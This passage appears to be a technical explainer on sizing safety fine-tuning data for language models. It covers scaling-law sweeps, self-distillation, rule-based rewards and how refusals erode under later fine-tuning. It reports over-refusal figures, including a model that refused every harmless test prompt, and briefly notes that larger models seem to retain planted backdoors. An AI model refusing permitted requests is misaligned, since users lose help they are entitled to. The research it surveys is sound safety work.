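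2. Train at least three small sizes from the same family on amounts of safety data spaced evenly on a log scale, such as 3,000, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000. Use the same examples and recipe at each size, and several random seeds.
3. At one size, repeat the runs with three times the general data. The change in the number needed gives an estimate of β.
4. Find the smallest amount that meets all three limits at each size, and fit a line through those amounts against model size on log scales. Then drop the smallest model and fit again. If the saving shrinks, plan with the smaller saving, because fits that lean on small models tend to underestimate the need at large ones.
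5. Train a few mixes at full size on either side of the estimate.
6. Give each new language, tool or other ability its own test, and add data for it until it passes.

Wu and Wei's probe experiments suggest how accurate step 4 is likely to be. Their fitted laws predicted the next model size's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. For Qwen2.5, fitting six sizes instead of three increased the number of predictions within 0.02 from 7 of 12 to 10 of 12.

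The developer's prediction is harder than the Qwen2.5 ones because it extrapolates further. Each Qwen2.5 prediction was for a model 2 to 2.3 times as large as the biggest one in the fit, while a 70B model is almost nine times as large as an 8B one. Adding a 20B or 30B model to the sweep would therefore help a good deal.

Forecasts from small models are least useful for targets close to the best a model can do, because a forecast error of 0.02 can greatly change the number of labels needed. At 70B, the law predicts a floor of 0.059, and reaching a target of 0.08 takes about 8,100 labels. If the true floor were 0.01 lower, the target would take 5,500 labels. If the floor were 0.01 higher, it would take 15,400, and if it were 0.02 higher, the target would be almost impossible to reach.

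The whole sweep takes less compute than two full-size training runs. Wu and Wei measure a run by parameters times examples, which is a fair stand-in for compute. Sizes of 1B, 3B and 8B, five amounts of safety data and three seeds make 45 runs. With a mix of 1 million examples, they take about 180 units, where a unit is a billion parameters times a million examples. Repeating the 8B runs with 3 million examples, once per amount, adds 120, for a total of about 300. A single pass of the 70B model over 3 million examples takes 210.

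In the invented case, sensible mixes for step 5 would contain about 35,000, 70,000 and 120,000 safety examples. If the 35,000 mix passes every limit, the developer can stop. If violations are too high at 35,000 and false refusals are already too high at 70,000, there may be no number in between that meets both limits, and the developer would then have to change the recipe.

Mou and colleagues tried a version of step 6. They split the 15 jailbreak types in their training data into three groups and trained on them one after another, as a developer would when red-teamers keep finding new attacks. With LoRA adapters and no general data, Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%, and its MMLU score ended less than a point lower. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters with DPO lowered the same model's MMLU score by ten points by the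 third round. If adapters behave this way at 70B, the developer could add safety data later without rebalancing the whole mix.

### Same data, different method

The training method can matter as much as model size. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs prompts but no written answers. It uses a frozen copy of the model as a guide. The copy gets each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse, and each harmless prompt with an instruction to help. The model in training gets only the prompt and writes its own answer. At every token of that answer, training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes, so training mostly affects the first few words, where an answer becomes either a refusal or a "Sure, here is".

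They compared self-distillation with a method in which the model first writes refusals under a similar instruction and then trains on them with SFT. They tested a 0.6B and a 1.5B model, using between 10% and 100% of a set of 40,000 prompts. Self-distillation did better at every amount, by an average of 6.6 points for the smaller model and 7.6 for the larger, on a score that combines three tests of harmful answers with two tests of false refusals. At 10% of the data, the leads were 8.3 and 5.5 points.

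Fu and colleagues' method keeps a steady lead over a rival as data size changes, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that it is insensitive to data size, because both methods could improve with more data. Another of their experiments, which used 96 harmful prompts with 96, 192, 480 or 960 harmless ones, gives a rough idea of how performance varies with data size.

| Model | Combined score, 96 harmful prompts (average of four mixes) | Combined score, all 40,000 prompts |
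|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 88.4 | 92.9 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.0 | 78.1 |

Using about 40 to 200 times as many prompts raised the score by only four or five points, though a developer with a strict limit might well need those points.

The combined score also hides large changes in false refusals. For the 0.6B model, the score varied little across the four amounts of harmless data, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, because changes in its parts offset one another. The false refusal rate on one of the two tests averaged 23.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points. The mix would therefore matter to a developer who sets a separate ceiling on false refusals.

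The wording of the instruction to refuse mattered more than the amount of data. With the same sets of prompts, the 0.6B model gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests with a mild instruction and 5% with a strict one. The strict instruction also raised false refusals from 0.3% to 23.5% on the test mentioned earlier.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to large models, since Fu and colleagues varied the amount of data only at 0.6B and 1.5B. With all 40,000 prompts, the lead over SFT was 5.5 points for Qwen3 0.6B, 3.1 for 1.7B and 0.3 for 8B. Larger models may already get most of the benefit from simpler training. If so, a more sophisticated method saves the most data on small models.

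### Rules in place of human labels

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a different way to save human work. The researchers broke their policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "the answer contains an apology." A grader model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a small formula turns the estimates into a reward. The researchers add this reward to an ordinary reward model's score during reinforcement learning.

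The researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. Automated filters selected about 6,700 safety prompts, and a model wrote four answers of varying quality to each. About 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the formula.

They also varied the percentage of the safety prompts that the model saw during reinforcement learning. With more prompts, safety improved, false refusals rose slightly, and refusal style improved the most. These runs used one model size, so they show how the results change with the amount of safety data but not with model size.

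The team also trained a comparison model on human-labeled safety data, which made up about 3% of the SFT data and 1% of the reward model's data. Human reviewers judged all its answers safe, but it answered only 84.7% of the harmless prompts. They judged the rule-based model's answers safe 97.3% of the time, and it answered 97.0% of the harmless prompts.

The team's first attempt with human data had gone much worse, which shows the risk of budgeting by share alone. Safety data made up 1% of the mix, and the model refused every harmless prompt in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones and learned to score refusals highly. The team fixed this by replacing bad answers to the harmless prompts with refusals.

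### Counting only the examples that correct a mistake

Developers can also choose better safety examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven narrow tasks and added 1% of safety data to protect its refusals. The average attack success rate was 59.2% with randomly chosen safety examples and 13.7% with examples chosen by their method.

The method gives the model each harmful prompt in a pool and compares its answer with the safe answer in the dataset. It uses the model's activations to measure how much closer each answer is to typical refusals than to typical harmful answers. The examples with the largest gap between the two answers go into the mix. In a simpler test, the researchers split a pool into prompts the model already refused and prompts it answered harmfully. Training on the second group gave lower attack success in all three models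 they tried.

Suppose an 8B model mishandles 40% of a pool of 100,000 prompts and a 70B model mishandles 20% (invented figures again). A random sample then contains half as many corrections for the larger model. A developer who sees no improvement from extra data at 70B may conclude that the model has had enough, when the extra data mostly covered prompts it already handled well. Choosing examples from each model's failures avoids this, but the datasets then differ between model sizes, as they did in the Egida experiments, and the budget has to be stated as the number of examples after selection.

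### Leaving room for later fine-tuning

Safety data also has to keep the model safe through any later training by the developer or customers. In the study that varied the safety share from 10% to 80%, Zhang and colleagues also trained the models further on 10,000 harmless instructions and tested them again. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer in runs with a 10% safety share.

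| Model | Type of safety answer | After safety training | After 10,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stock refusal | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Explanation of the harm | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | Stock refusal | 24% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | Explanation of the harm | 11% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | Stock refusal | 42% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | Explanation of the harm | 35% | 61% |

Models trained on explanations kept more of their safety than models trained on stock refusals, but no model kept most of it. Harmfulness rose with the amount of later training, fastest in the middle of the range from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then leveled off.

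A larger safety share did more to keep models safe through later training than to make them safe right after safety training. At very high shares, the immediate benefit disappeared and the models' ordinary answers got noticeably worse. A budget that just meets the violation limit at the end of safety training will therefore probably be too small if more training follows. It is safer to measure violations at the end of the whole pipeline and find the smallest amount of safety data that meets the limit there.

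All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models might retain their refusals better, as they seem to retain planted backdoors, which would be another reason for a smaller safety data budget for a 70B model. Nobody in this line of work has tested whether they do.

### What developers publish, and what examples cost

Published safety shares offer a loose check on a budget like the invented one. Llama 2's share was about 10% and Tulu 3's about 12%, both close to the 10% in the invented 8B mix. OpenAI's 3% in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* is close to the 3.3% that results from keeping the same safety count at 70B. That similarity means little, because the 3% comes from an experimental baseline with a much-reduced data mix, which OpenAI doesn't present as a product recipe.

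To be useful for budgeting, a disclosure would need to include the number of safety examples and the total number of examples for each model size, which Meta left out for Llama 3. It would also need to include the split between adversarial and borderline prompts, the two resulting error rates, and who wrote the answers, since that determines what the examples cost.

When people wrote the safety data, needing less of it for a larger model mainly saved labor, and the compute saved hardly mattered. Tulu 3's 70B model took 3,200 GPU-hours of SFT, and its safety examples account for about 380 of those hours if they were of average length. At five minutes each, writing or checking the 110,983 safety examples in that mix would take about 9,200 hours. Cutting the count by two thirds would save roughly 6,200 hours of human work but only about 250 GPU-hours.

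Models can write safety training answers in place of people. OpenAI's researchers labeled 518 answers and had a model write the rest. Zhang and colleagues had a chat model explain why each request was harmful and used the explanations as training answers. Fu and colleagues' method stores no answers, but the model has to generate one for every prompt during training, which takes more compute than reading a finished example.

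High-quality harmful prompts remain scarce, according to Fu and colleagues. They say curated sets usually contain hundreds or thousands, while harmless instructions are available in far larger numbers. Machines can rewrite existing prompts to produce more, but a model learns less from ten rewrites of one request than from ten different requests.

When answers are cheap to produce, developers have less reason to look for the smallest budget that meets the violation limit. It becomes more important to find the largest budget that stays within the limits on false refusals and lost capability. That maximum may be lower for larger models, as it was for Llama 70B in the Egida experiments. A developer who keeps all 300,000 examples because they are cheap could end up with an assistant that refuses harmless requests.

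### Small models distilled from large ones

Developers increasingly train small models on the answers of large ones, and the safety of a small model trained this way depends partly on what those answers contain. If they include refusals, the distillation data contain some safety data that a count of examples labeled as safety data will miss. If they are mostly mathematics and code, training on them can weaken the small model's existing tendency to refuse.

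In Fu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's distilled 8B model gave harmful answers to 54.8% of requests before any new safety training, averaged over three tests, while Qwen3 8B gave them to 27.3%. A developer who compared a distilled 8B model with a 70B model trained in the usual way would find that the smaller one needs more safety data and might blame its size.

Safety data from a larger model isn't automatically good either, and can make a model less safe. One of Fu and colleagues' baselines trained each model on safe answers written by a distilled 70B model. For Qwen3 8B, training on 40,000 of these answers raised the average harmful rate from 27.3% to 34.0%. Training the same model on its own refusals, written under an instruction to refuse, cut the rate to 1.1%. The two sets of answers differed in content as well as in who wrote them, so the comparison doesn't prove that a model's own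 answers are always better.

OpenAI's researchers had more success using a large model as a judge. A model of roughly GPT-4's size graded the answers of a much smaller model trained with about 0.5% as much compute. On the hand-labeled answers, the large grader was 93.6% accurate, compared with 74.8% for a grader the size of the model being trained. With larger graders, the trained model refused fewer harmless requests, and its safety stayed about the same.

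This suggests that a developer training both sizes could reverse the order of the work and give the 70B model its safety data first, using the procedure above. The 70B model can then grade the 8B model's answers and help find the prompts that the 8B model gets wrong. The 8B model may still need more examples than the 70B model, but people would have to write far fewer of them.
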